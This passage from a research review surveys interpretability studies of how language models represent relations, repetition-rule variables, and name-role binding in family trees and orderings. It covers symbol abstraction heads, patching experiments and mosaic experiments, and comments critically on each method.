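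Training on the task changed the RSA results much more than the decoding results. The correlation between BERT's distances and a matrix of relation types was 0.04 before training and 0.77 after BERT was trained to classify the three types. A linear classifier identified the type of unseen pairs with 79% accuracy before this training, and the trained model reached 90%. When Gawin shuffled the labels, accuracy was near chance.

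Gawin concludes that BERT has no abstract schemas for relations until it learns them from labelled examples. The low RSA score is weak evidence for this, because the particular concepts in a pair may affect the distances far more than their relation does. The classifier's success on new pairs suggests that some general information about the relation type was available before training. Training made that information a much larger part of the activity, as expected when a network is rewarded for separating the types.

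The classifier could also have succeeded without any information about how the two concepts are related. "Animal" is a broad category, "wood" is a material and "cooking" is an activity, so the second concept alone often suggests the type of relation. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the second concept and the label. A better control would be to train a classifier on the second concept alone, or to test the original classifier on second concepts that appear in several types of relation.

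### The same pattern in distant domains

In all the studies so far in this section, a shared code meant a shared direction or a shared decoder. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for domains that have the same internal arrangement but use different directions. For example, they compared 18 terms for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", with numerical temperatures.

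For each concept, the researchers took the difference between a model's average activity on texts with the concept and on texts without it. They call the arrow from one concept to another in the same domain a "move". For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They computed the cosine between every pair of moves within each domain, then measured how well the two domains' sets of cosines agreed.

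In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the rank correlation was 0.62. When the researchers paired water words with temperatures at random, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time. The corresponding moves were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07. PS between the domains would therefore be near zero, and a decoder for "warmer" trained on water words would probably fail on numbers, even though the domains share a pattern. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the shared arrangement lets the model compare domains through a simple map, but they did not test whether the model uses such a map.

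The pattern may also come from a property of the individual items. Each water word has a typical temperature. If the model places the words and the numbers along similarly curved lines from cold to hot, the moves will agree even if the model doesn't represent the link between boiling water and 100 °C.

The researchers found similar agreement between size and importance, and between war and argument, in three models. A comparison of food with ideas gave less stable results. War and argument do not form a simple scale, so a single ordered property cannot explain their agreement. But broad categories could explain some of it, because the matched words are often of the same kind, while random pairing mixes kinds. For example, "ally" and "supporter" are both people, and "attack" and "criticise" are both actions. Shuffling only within each category would be a stricter test.

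Cowley and colleagues came closest to testing roles when they compared professions. They matched six roles, including practitioner, recipient and venue, across medicine, law, dentistry, property sales and teaching. The arrangement of moves agreed better than chance for only two of the ten pairs of professions. However, the corresponding moves pointed in similar directions in all ten pairs, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.55, which is more than random pairings would explain. The professions therefore share something by this measure, which is close to PS.

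Clinics, law firms and schools are all places, so the similarity may still reflect the kind of entity rather than the role. To separate a role from the kind of entity that usually fills it, an experimenter would have to put the same entity in different roles, for example by making a doctor another doctor's patient.

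## Repetition rules over arbitrary symbols

Meaningless syllables can fill any role, unlike a doctor and a clinic, which cannot easily trade roles. In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used such syllables to test whether seven-month-old infants learn rules. For two minutes, some infants heard ABA sequences, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB sequences, such as "ga ti ti". Then all the infants heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the light next to the loudspeaker when it played the unfamiliar pattern.

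Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about variables, for example that the first item is the same as the third, whatever the items are. They also trained a popular type of recurrent network on the sequences, and it could not tell the two patterns apart when they were made of new syllables. According to *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019), Marcus and colleagues took this failure as a sign that networks without symbolic operations are inherently limited.

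The evidence from infants is mixed. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original stimuli and 96 infants in four laboratories, and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3*, a preprint on another multi-laboratory study, reports that dozens of studies have replicated and extended the finding, though questions remain about how general it is. Researchers can test the claim about networks without settling whether infants learn the rules.

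### Words the network has never seen

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, showed that a neural network can generalise to items that share no features with those in its training data. Both critics and supporters of neural networks had inferred that this was impossible from the way training adjusts weights. If each word has its own input unit, the unit for "wo" is never active while the network trains on other words, so training does not adjust the weights that lead from it.

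They described each word in a sequence by three numbers, recording whether it appears in the first, second and third positions. In "wo fe wo", the numbers are (1, 0, 1) for "wo" and (0, 1, 0) for "fe". In "wo fe fe", they are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The network applies the same two sets of weights, called filters, to every word and keeps each filter's highest score. With filters of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), an ABA sequence scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second, and an ABB sequence scores 1 on the first and 2 on the second. This works for any words because no weight is specific to a particular word.

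Mitchell and Bowers compared this network, which uses the same weights for every word, with a version that has separate weights for each word. They trained both on 32 sequences and tested them on four sequences of new words. Over 100 training runs, the network with shared weights was right 100% of the time and the version with separate weights was right 45% of the time, which is about chance. The result refutes the claim that generalisation needs shared features. But the network with shared weights did not have to learn that words are interchangeable, because its design made it treat them all the same way.

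The filters are still tied to the first, second and third positions. A network can therefore ignore which words it receives and still be unable to apply a rule at new positions, so the two abilities need separate tests. In another experiment, Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers, but only even ones, so the last digit was always 0. An ordinary network then copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly, while one that shared weights across positions copied them all.

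### Three stages on one prompt

Nobody built a rule about repetition into language models, yet they can follow one. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts like this one, made of random tokens:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

The right continuation is "ks". With two complete examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time. The test is easier than Marcus's in one respect, because the model had a learned vector for every token and only the combinations were new.

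Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. The first takes place in the early layers, at the last word of each example. When the model reaches the second "iac", an attention head compares it with the earlier words and finds a match in first place. The head's output is a weighted sum,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of attention to the first and second words and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors it collects from them. Ideally, a₁ is near 1 and a₂ near 0. The hypothesis is that v₁ does not contain the word "iac" but only the fact that it came first in its line. The output is then the same for "iac" and "ptest". Yang and colleagues call this output the variable A, and the heads that produce it symbol abstraction heads.

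In the middle layers, other heads work at the final "^", where the model has to produce the missing word. They attend to the last word of each finished line, where the symbol is A both times, and predict that A comes next. Yang and colleagues call these symbolic induction heads. In the later layers, retrieval heads use A as a pointer to the matching word in the unfinished line, "ks", and copy that word to the output. If the examples had been "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and "ptest ^ yi ^ yi", the first stage would have produced B and the last would have copied "ixe".

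The attention patterns in Llama 3.1 70B largely matched this account. The symbolic induction heads differ from the induction heads that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) described, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. That paper noted that such heads sometimes match more abstract patterns too, but across all heads the scores for the two types correlated at only 0.11.

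### Changing the rule or the words

A head that carries A and a head that carries "ks" would both help the model answer correctly. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues patched activity into the prompt above from two other prompts. The first has the opposite rule, with the lines "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks" (separators omitted), but its answer is still "ks". The second keeps the rule and both examples but reverses the last line to "ixe ks", so its answer is "ixe".

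| Source of the patched activity | If the activity carries the variable | If it carries the word |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite rule, same answer | answer moves to "ixe" | answer stays "ks" |
| Same rule, last line reversed | answer stays "ks" | answer moves to "ixe" |

They measured the effect by how much the patch raised the model's score for "ixe" relative to its score for "ks":

s = (score for "ixe" − score for "ks")after − (score for "ixe" − score for "ks")before

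Activity from the prompt with the opposite rule had an effect in the early layers, mainly at the last word of each example, and in the middle layers at the final "^". Activity from the reversed prompt had its effect at the final "^" in later layers. A permutation test that limited the chance of any false positive among all heads to 5% left a fairly small set of heads for each stage. The score shows which way a patch moves the model's preference, but not how often the model changes its answer.

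The researchers also applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the heads' outputs. They arranged each of 40 sets of words into four prompts, then compared the similarities between the outputs with two predicted matrices, one for variables and one for words.

| Heads | Correlation with variables | Correlation with words |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
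| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the abstraction heads still carry some information about the words. To check whether part of the output is nevertheless the same for all words, Yang and colleagues trained a linear decoder on one set of prompts and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. By the standard used for the monkeys' context code, the variable is explicit. (On trials where the model answered wrongly, the RSA correlation with variables was lower, 0.47 rather than 0.52 for the abstraction heads and 0.49 rather than 0.63 for the symbolic induction heads.)

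Finally, the researchers removed heads one by one, starting with the highest scores. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the highest-scoring heads for the task. The researchers did not report whether the model could still do other tasks without these heads, so it may use them for those too.

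### Variables or places

These tests show that the code does not depend on the particular words. It is less clear whether the code is also independent of position, and the answer depends on which position one means.

The heads record more than the current word's position. In the patching experiment, the last word of each example is the same word in the same place under both rules, and only its relation to the two earlier words differs. Neither its identity nor its position can therefore explain the effect.

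But the code could still record the position of the matching word. "A" would then mean "same as the first word in the line" and "B" would mean "same as the second". In every ABA or ABB line, A comes first and B comes second, so this code would pass the patching tests and the decoder test just as a more abstract variable would. Yang and colleagues themselves hypothesize that the abstraction heads collect relative position. They report that the vectors these heads collect match the matrix for variables (0.67), but they measured this at the first two words of each line, where the same matrix also describes position. When the model processes "iac" and "ilege" in the first line, only their order distinguishes A from B.

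One analysis did separate position from variables. The researchers used four-item rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to test whether the symbolic induction heads find the right place in earlier examples by its position within the line or by the variable in the previous place. The similarities matched position better, both for queries, which specify what a head looks for (0.63 against 0.33), and for keys, which it searches (0.73 against 0.29). Position codes are therefore part of the mechanism, at least where it lines up one example with another.

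The same four-item rules would allow a more direct test. Suppose the examples follow AABA and the last line begins "ks ks ixe", so the answer is "ks". An experimenter could patch in the activity of the symbolic induction heads from an ABB prompt, where they predict B. The answer should stay "ks" if B means "the second word in the line", but change to "ixe" if B means "the second distinct word". A change to "ixe" would be strong evidence for a variable that can move between positions. An unchanged answer would be hard to interpret, because the patch might have failed.

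An attention head may also use both position and symbol identity. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) describes a task in which a symbol appears at least twice in a list, each time with a number, and the model must return the number from the last occurrence. The paper proves that a simple one-layer model cannot solve this task if its attention head works purely by position or purely by symbol.

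A pointer to an earlier position in the sequence would be enough to settle the dispute that Marcus began. It lets the model apply the rule to any words, and the model computes the pointer by comparing words with one another. The experiments have not shown a variable that keeps its identity when it moves to another position.

### Networks trained only on repetition rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out where such mechanisms come from. Webb also co-authored the Llama study. Each prompt had one example and two words of a second, with no separators. The standard network had the same design as GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

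The networks developed symbol abstraction heads with the expected attention patterns, similarities and patching effects, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the later layers transformed the activity at the last word differently under the two rules, which put the correct word in the part of the activity that determines the output. The first stage, symbol abstraction, therefore reappeared, but the other two stages are only one possible way of applying the rule.

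Yang and colleagues tested 13 models and found all three types of head in every model from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They found no robust sign of abstraction heads in the original GPT-2 models, which also did poorly on the task. They suggested that the mechanisms may need a large enough model or enough training data. But a network the size of GPT-2 Small can develop abstraction heads, so size alone cannot have been the obstacle for that model. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even two layers are enough to learn abstract templates.

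Li and Webb's main measure is close to the intervention that the monkey studies lacked. They averaged the activity at the last word of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. On a new ABA prompt with other words, they subtracted the first average and added the second:

z ← z − z̄(ABA) + z̄(ABB)

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. The flip rate reached 100% with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, so a direction estimated from some words controlled which rule the network applied to others. However, the researchers made the change at every layer at once. Each layer passes its activity to the next, so the changes accumulate and may push the activity further than it normally goes.

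Networks that were equally good at the task could differ greatly on this measure. All the networks in the table had reached 95% accuracy.

| Vocabulary | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The two networks with low flip rates developed high ones if training continued long after they had learned the task. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data push a network away from statistical shortcuts and towards symbolic mechanisms. But the ten rules had five items each, while the two rules had three, so the number of rules may not explain the whole difference. A flip rate of zero shows only that the rule does not depend on this direction at this word, and the network could still compare the words elsewhere.

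A behavioural test supports the conclusion. In some training sets, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, and Li and Webb swapped the two groups for the test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with larger vocabularies did well, even though no token had filled its new role in training. This comes close to the problem that Marcus posed. Networks without attention behaved the same way, so attention is not necessary. But these networks still used a single table of vectors for tokens in every position, so they kept some of the weight sharing that Mitchell and Bowers had used.

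Li and Webb also report that in layers 0 to 4, a decoder trained under one rule identified which of two query words had role A with 100% accuracy under the other rule. They take this as evidence that early layers represent roles abstractly. However, every query used the same two words, and the decoder read the activity at the second. If that word was "ks", the first must have been "ixe", so the decoder only had to recognise the second word. Here too, A was always the first word of the query, so the experiment cannot separate role from position.

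### Other rules, other formats

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on letter strings, where the model had to replace a letter with its successor or predecessor, and on synonyms and antonyms. They found heads of all three types in roughly the expected order of layers, but these were mostly not the same heads as before. The abstraction heads' scores for repetition rules correlated at 0.20 with their scores for letter strings and 0.08 with those for synonyms and antonyms. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation with synonyms and antonyms was −0.63. The model may use a similar sequence of steps for each task without having one set of heads that handles variables in general. These extra tasks also lack the decoder test across new items.

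The prompts for the repetition rules all used the same layout, with "^" between words and a new line for each example. The code for A and B might depend on this layout, because the symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.86), and Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change a great deal with the format of the prompt. Training a decoder on this layout and testing it on another, such as comma-separated lists, would show whether the code also changes with format.

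The task also gives each line its own words, so a match points to a single earlier place. In more repetitive text, a match may point to many places, and the model has to track position by other means. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that leading models make mistakes when copying a string of binary digits exactly, and that accuracy falls as the input becomes more repetitive. The paper traces these mistakes to how transformers encode position, and reports that models with a two-dimensional position code copied much more accurately.

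## Family trees and orderings with changed names

To follow a repetition rule, a model only has to detect that two words are the same, but to reason about families and orderings, it must combine relations. For example, a text may say that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol, leaving the reader to infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) examines how language models store such a text and whether they keep the arrangement of the people separate from the people's names. Most of its evidence comes from changing the models' internal activity rather than decoding it.

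### Two statements and a question

Each prompt states two relationships among three entities and then asks a question, with no worked examples. There are 14 settings in four groups.

| Group | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | mothers and daughters; ancestors and descendants | Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. |
| Orderings | age, height, speed, company rank, exact age difference, three kinds of spatial order | Alice is older than Beth. Beth is older than Carol. |
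| Signed interactions | gene networks; neural circuits | axs activates bpy. bpy activates chh. |
| Equivalence | propositions; variables | x is equal to y. y is equal to z. |

Most questions have the answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", but for family trees the researchers also asked for names, as in "Who is Carol's grandmother?" They tested 11 open-weight models (three from Gemma 3, two from Llama 3.1 and six from Qwen3) with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably. These models did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the usual names, so their performance did not depend on prior information about names like "Alice".

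However, the relation words did not change, and "daughter" and "older than" appear many times in every model's training data. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) replaces these words too. It presents 500 family graphs once in ordinary English and once with made-up relations, for example defining "nuk (x,y)" to mean that x is a parent of y. It reports that the presentation affects how models reason about kinship. But the made-up version also uses logical notation instead of sentences, so the new words may not be the only cause.

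### Eve in Beth's place

Qin and colleagues recorded each model's vectors for the two statements, which form a grid with one row per token and one column per layer. In what they call a mosaic experiment, they combined rows from the grids of different prompts, held the combined grid fixed and asked the model a question. The model could get information about the statements only from this grid, so its answers show what information the grid holds in a usable form.

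The main experiment uses two families:

Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona.

The researchers replaced the row for the first "Beth" with the row for the first "Eve", and then asked about Eve's mother.

They considered two hypotheses. Under attribute tagging, the model stores a relationship as a property of one person. When it reaches "Eve", it adds a pattern that means "has mother Daisy", much as models seem to attach facts from training to the names they concern. This pattern would move with the row, so the model should treat Daisy as Eve's mother. Under identity–structure binding, the model represents the family without names and attaches each name to a place in that representation. Eve's row would then contain her name and a marker for the middle person, the place Beth had in the other family, so the model should treat Alice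 as Eve's mother.

The models' answers fitted the second hypothesis. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B for the name of Eve's mother, it answered with Alice's name, and the mosaic barely raised the probability of Daisy's. The pattern was similar in every setting and for every model that could do the task.

### Token order, separate pairs or one graph

The result shows that something in the grid stays the same when the names change, but not what it is. Qin and colleagues compared three possibilities.

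The model might store only the order of the words, in which case the mosaic would be "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol." It might instead store two separate mother–daughter pairs, with a name attached to each of the four places. Beth would be the daughter in one pair and the mother in the other, and only her name would connect them, so putting Eve in the first pair would remove the connection. Or it might store a single graph with three places, in which the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second are the same person. Eve would then take Beth's place in both relationships.

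| Question about the mosaic | Word order | Separate pairs | One graph | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Eve's mother? | Alice | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Who is Eve's daughter? | nobody | nobody | Carol | Carol |
| Who is Alice's granddaughter? | nobody | nobody | Carol | Carol |

The question about Eve's daughter is the most informative, because no prompt contained both Eve and Carol. The answer about Alice's granddaughter is weaker evidence, because the row for "Carol" comes from the intact original prompt and could already have encoded that she is Alice's granddaughter.

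Two more experiments tested the word-order account. In the first, the researchers swapped the rows for "Alice" and the first "Beth" after the model had read the prompt, so the transformer gave each row the position signal for the other's place. A model that used this signal to reconstruct the sentence would answer as if Beth had a daughter called Alice, but the answers hardly changed.

The model might also add its own position code to the activity. The researchers tested this by inserting spaces before the statements, which let them record "Alice" at the token position where "Beth" normally stood, and vice versa. Putting these rows into the ordinary prompt again made little difference. The code therefore does not record a token's position in the prompt, though it could still record the order in which the prompt introduces the people.

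### A name plus a role

Qin and colleagues then asked how the model attaches a name to its place. In the simplest case, the activity at a name is a sum:

a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s)

Let a(n, s) be the row for name n in role s, where a role is a position in the graph. This is a factorised code, so the vector from a name's row in one role to its row in another should be the same for every name, giving a parallelism score near 1.

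The researchers tested the formula by intervention. They recorded Daisy's row in two prompts, one in which she was the grandmother and came first, and another in which she was the granddaughter and came last. Subtracting one row from the other should cancel her name:

a(Daisy, last) − a(Daisy, first) ≈ role(last) − role(first)

They added this role-swap vector to Alice's row in a different family and subtracted it from Carol's. If the formula holds, this swaps their roles but not their names. The models did answer as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter.

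The swap worked in most settings. The exceptions were in orderings, particularly the spatial ones, and in settings where a model did the task poorly. Qin and colleagues suspect that models copy information about a name to the tokens after it, and the swap leaves those tokens unchanged. The two equivalence settings cannot test the formula, because if x, y and z are all equal, exchanging x and z changes nothing.

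A successful swap does not require the whole row to be a sum. Suppose that each combination of name and role also has a pattern of its own. The altered row for Alice is

a(Alice, first) + a(Daisy, last) − a(Daisy, first)

If later parts of the model read names and roles with weighted sums, the result is the sum of what they would read from each of the three terms. The name is then Alice plus Daisy minus Daisy, which leaves Alice, and the role is first plus last minus first, which leaves last. The swap could therefore succeed even with a conjunctive code, just as adding the car's arrow made the network brake for a bicycle.

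The experiment shows that names and roles combine additively for the model's own readout, but it doesn't show how much of the activity follows the formula. Comparing role-swap vectors from many names would measure that. A purely conjunctive code is unlikely because the model would need a suitable readout for every combination of name and role, including those with invented names. The swap seems to have worked for neural circuits, where all the names are invented.

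### Combining relations when the question comes

The prompt never states that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. A model could infer this while processing the prompt and represent Carol's position in the whole family. Or it could store only the two stated links and combine them when a question requires it. Qin and colleagues call these strategies prospective and retrospective composition, respectively.

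To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used a second prompt that differs only in its first relationship: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Carol is Alice's sister. They copied this prompt's rows from "has daughter" through "Carol" into the grid for the original prompt. If the model computes Carol's location while reading, these rows should contain the information that she is Alice's sister. If they contain only the link from Beth to Carol, the model should combine it with the original first statement and treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

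The models mostly treated her as the granddaughter, which supports retrospective composition, but there were exceptions, especially in family trees. When the researchers reversed the roles of the two prompts, Gemma 3 27B followed the transferred rows on some questions and the original prompt on another. It also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, which was the same in both prompts. Llama 3.1 70B showed an exception even with the original arrangement. In a plot of its activity, the vectors at the second "daughter" depended on both relationships, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the latest one. The models thus seem to have some of both kinds of information, and Qin and colleagues do not know what determines which kind the models use.

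Behavioural evidence also suggests that models combine stated relations late. If a model placed items on a line as it read, distant items should be easier to compare than close ones, as they were for Miconi and Kay's networks, but if it combines the links one by one, they should be harder. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on orders they would know from training, such as countries by population, and on invented orders that the prompt stated one neighbouring pair at a time. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar orders and fell for the invented ones. Forty volunteers showed the same contrast between an ordering they had practised and orderings they had just read.

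The difference seems to depend on training. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that small transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs from one order arranged the items along a line by rank. Russin and colleagues erased the direction that encodes a familiar order in Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on that order fell, but the model could still reason step by step about an order in the prompt. Removing 32 attention heads that read the stated relations impaired reasoning about the order in the prompt but not accuracy on the familiar order.

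### What a role contains

If a model does not work out that Carol is the granddaughter until it is asked, the activity at her name probably does not contain the role "granddaughter". The role in the additive formula may then only label a place in the graph, such as "third person mentioned". The main mosaic experiment's prompts introduce the people in the same order, and inserting spaces does not change this. The role-swap vector likewise goes from the first person mentioned to the last.

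A simple change to the test prompt would show whether the role-swap vector encodes order of mention or family role. The experimenter would estimate the vector from "has daughter" prompts as before, but apply it to "Carol has mother Beth. Beth has mother Alice." This describes the same family but names the granddaughter first. If the vector encodes order of mention, adding it to Carol and subtracting it from Alice should make them swap roles in the model's answers. If it encodes family role, it should strengthen the role each already has, and the answers should stay the same.

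Either result would be compatible with a separation of structure from names. The second "Beth" evidently shares a label with the first, so the label belongs to the person rather than to the word's place in the sentence. But if the labels follow order of mention, the model would store links between numbered people and derive "grandmother" from those links when needed.

### False memories that work in one direction

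Attention heads search tokens' keys and pass information from their values to later tokens. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that represents names and roles separately would have to find Beth's role from her name, move to her mother's role and then find the name attached to it. The first step requires a name in the key and a role in the value, and the last step requires the reverse.

Qin and colleagues removed name information from selected keys and values by replacing each with its average over 100 prompts with different names. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later layers, but failed when names remained only in the values of earlier layers and the keys of later layers. This fits the proposed order of steps, in which the models first map names to roles and then map roles back to names.

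The researchers kept removing name information wherever it seemed to matter least. For family-tree questions that ask for a name, Gemma 3 27B could answer with this information left in only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total. For yes-or-no questions, the share left ranged from 0.7% for neural circuits to 11.4% for gene networks. These keys and values are enough to answer the questions but not necessary, because at some stages of the procedure the name information that the researchers had removed was also enough by itself.

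They then edited this small set by replacing the values at "Alice" with those from "Daisy" in another prompt, leaving the keys unchanged. When asked for Alice's daughter, the model still answered with Beth's name, but when asked for Beth's mother, it answered with Daisy's, and no single family fits both answers. To answer the first question, the model uses Alice's name to find her role, which depends on the unchanged keys. Its last step in answering the second is to retrieve the name attached to the mother's role, which depends on the changed values.

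This is strong evidence that the models look up names and roles separately. They process text from left to right, so the activity at "Alice" cannot contain anything about Beth, who appears later. The edit must have changed the name attached to the mother's place rather than a stored fact about Beth.

The effect depends on the form of the question. For yes-or-no questions, replacing the keys changed the answers in both directions. Qin and colleagues point out that a model can answer "Is Beth's mother Alice?" by finding the roles of both names and comparing them, without retrieving a name. Some edits in the ordering settings had unexpected effects, perhaps because copies of the same information remained elsewhere.

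### Earlier accounts of binding

The mosaic experiments build on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). Feng and Steinhardt gave models prompts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks Alice and France with one abstract label, or binding ID, and Bob and Thailand with another. In their account, the model answers by finding the country whose label matches the person's.

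Here too, the activity at a country or a person was approximately the sum of a vector for the item and a vector for the label. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two label vectors from 500 samples and used it to swap the labels. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the original answer after the swap.

| Labels exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
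|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Each exchange alone reversed the answers, but the two together cancelled out. An edit that merely damaged the activity would not produce this pattern, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The labels also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, labels taken from the same task gave 88% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Labels from a task about fruit gave 80%, and labels from one about coloured shapes gave 71%. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task for which models used another mechanism.

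In their prompts, each person belongs to only one pair, so the label only needs to mark that pair. In Qin and colleagues' prompts, Beth's label also has to connect two statements.

The results are more complicated for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found three ways that models retrieve an answer. Suppose one prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim, and a second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer.

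| Mechanism | What the copied activity specifies | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group in the list | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answers at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of them in the middle. There the signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score for each group i as

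score(i) = broad peak around the position + spike at the lexical match + spike at the reflexive match

For Gemma 2 2B, this formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own. Predictions based on position alone reached 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms both depend on particular words. In short texts, models may therefore use labels that don't depend on names, then rely more on names as the number of entities grows. Qin and colleagues' prompts have only three entities, so they may show the clearest separation of names from structure.

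Labels based on order do appear in somewhat longer texts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages that gave several facts about each of several people, such as their birthplace and current home. A linear decoder could read from the activity at each place name which person the fact was about and which relation it concerned, both numbered by order of appearance. Plotted on two axes, the facts formed a grid. Shifting the activity from one relation number to the next moved the model's preference towards the answer for the next relation, while disturbing random directions had little effect. This fits the idea that a role is just an order-of-mention label, although a decoder trained on order would also find order if the model's labels merely correlated with it.

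### From readable to used

Interventions can show whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row. At the tokens describing a character, a probe could read that character's trait and the previous character's, in two nearly unrelated sets of directions. The model used the information about the previous character to answer who came after Alice, or whether two neighbours had conflicting traits. It did not use that information to answer whether anyone was tall or to give the tall character's name, although a probe could read the answers.

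The same could be true of Eve's row. The model read "Daisy has daughter" just before "Eve", so a probe might well find Daisy's name there. A researcher with only that result might have concluded in favour of attribute tagging. The mosaic shows that the model does not use that information to answer, but not that the information is absent.

Interventions also have weaknesses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push activity outside its natural range, which can trigger circuits the network would not otherwise use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews related problems, including patches that succeed through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how often this happens. It also cites a result that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

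That last problem affects Qin and colleagues' work less, because they exchange whole rows or add a single vector instead of fitting a flexible mapping. But their mosaics describe impossible texts. In the main experiment, the same person is first called Eve and later Beth, and when the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B who Alice's daughter was, it split the probability between the two names. Several different edits produced the answers that the same account predicts, which makes an accidental success less likely. Measuring how far the mosaics are from ordinary activity would be a useful check.

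The prompts are also very simple, with two statements that share a middle entity and names that are each a single token. A chain of three people does not test whether a model can store a branching family, with several children or two routes between the same people. The researchers also switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. They suggest that a model may reorganise its representation as it writes out its reasoning, and Russin and colleagues found that models needed more reasoning tokens for more distant items in a new order.

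Mosaic experiments need access to a model's internal activity, so all 11 models have open weights. The strongest models may bind entities differently from these. Bogdan and Lindsey asked what Bob prepares in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." This structure seems to require a model to keep two relationships at one token. Most of the models they tried, including open-weight ones larger than any in Qin and colleagues' study, had trouble with such questions, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. Only the developers of those two models could run a mosaic experiment to find out how.

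## Grids and planning worlds described in text

A prompt about three relatives contains so little information that a model can store all of it as one graph of names. Larger worlds contain details that matter for some tasks but not others. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) asked whether a model that plans actions keeps track of the whole scene or only what its goal requires.

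### What a planner can forget

Each prompt in the main dataset describes a row of containers, the objects in them and the position of an agent. In one example, Bucket A holds a car and a key, Basket C holds a crown, and three more containers hold other objects. The prompt then describes a target arrangement, and the model has to write the moves the agent should make to produce it. The crown is already in the right place, so a model could write a correct plan without keeping track of it.

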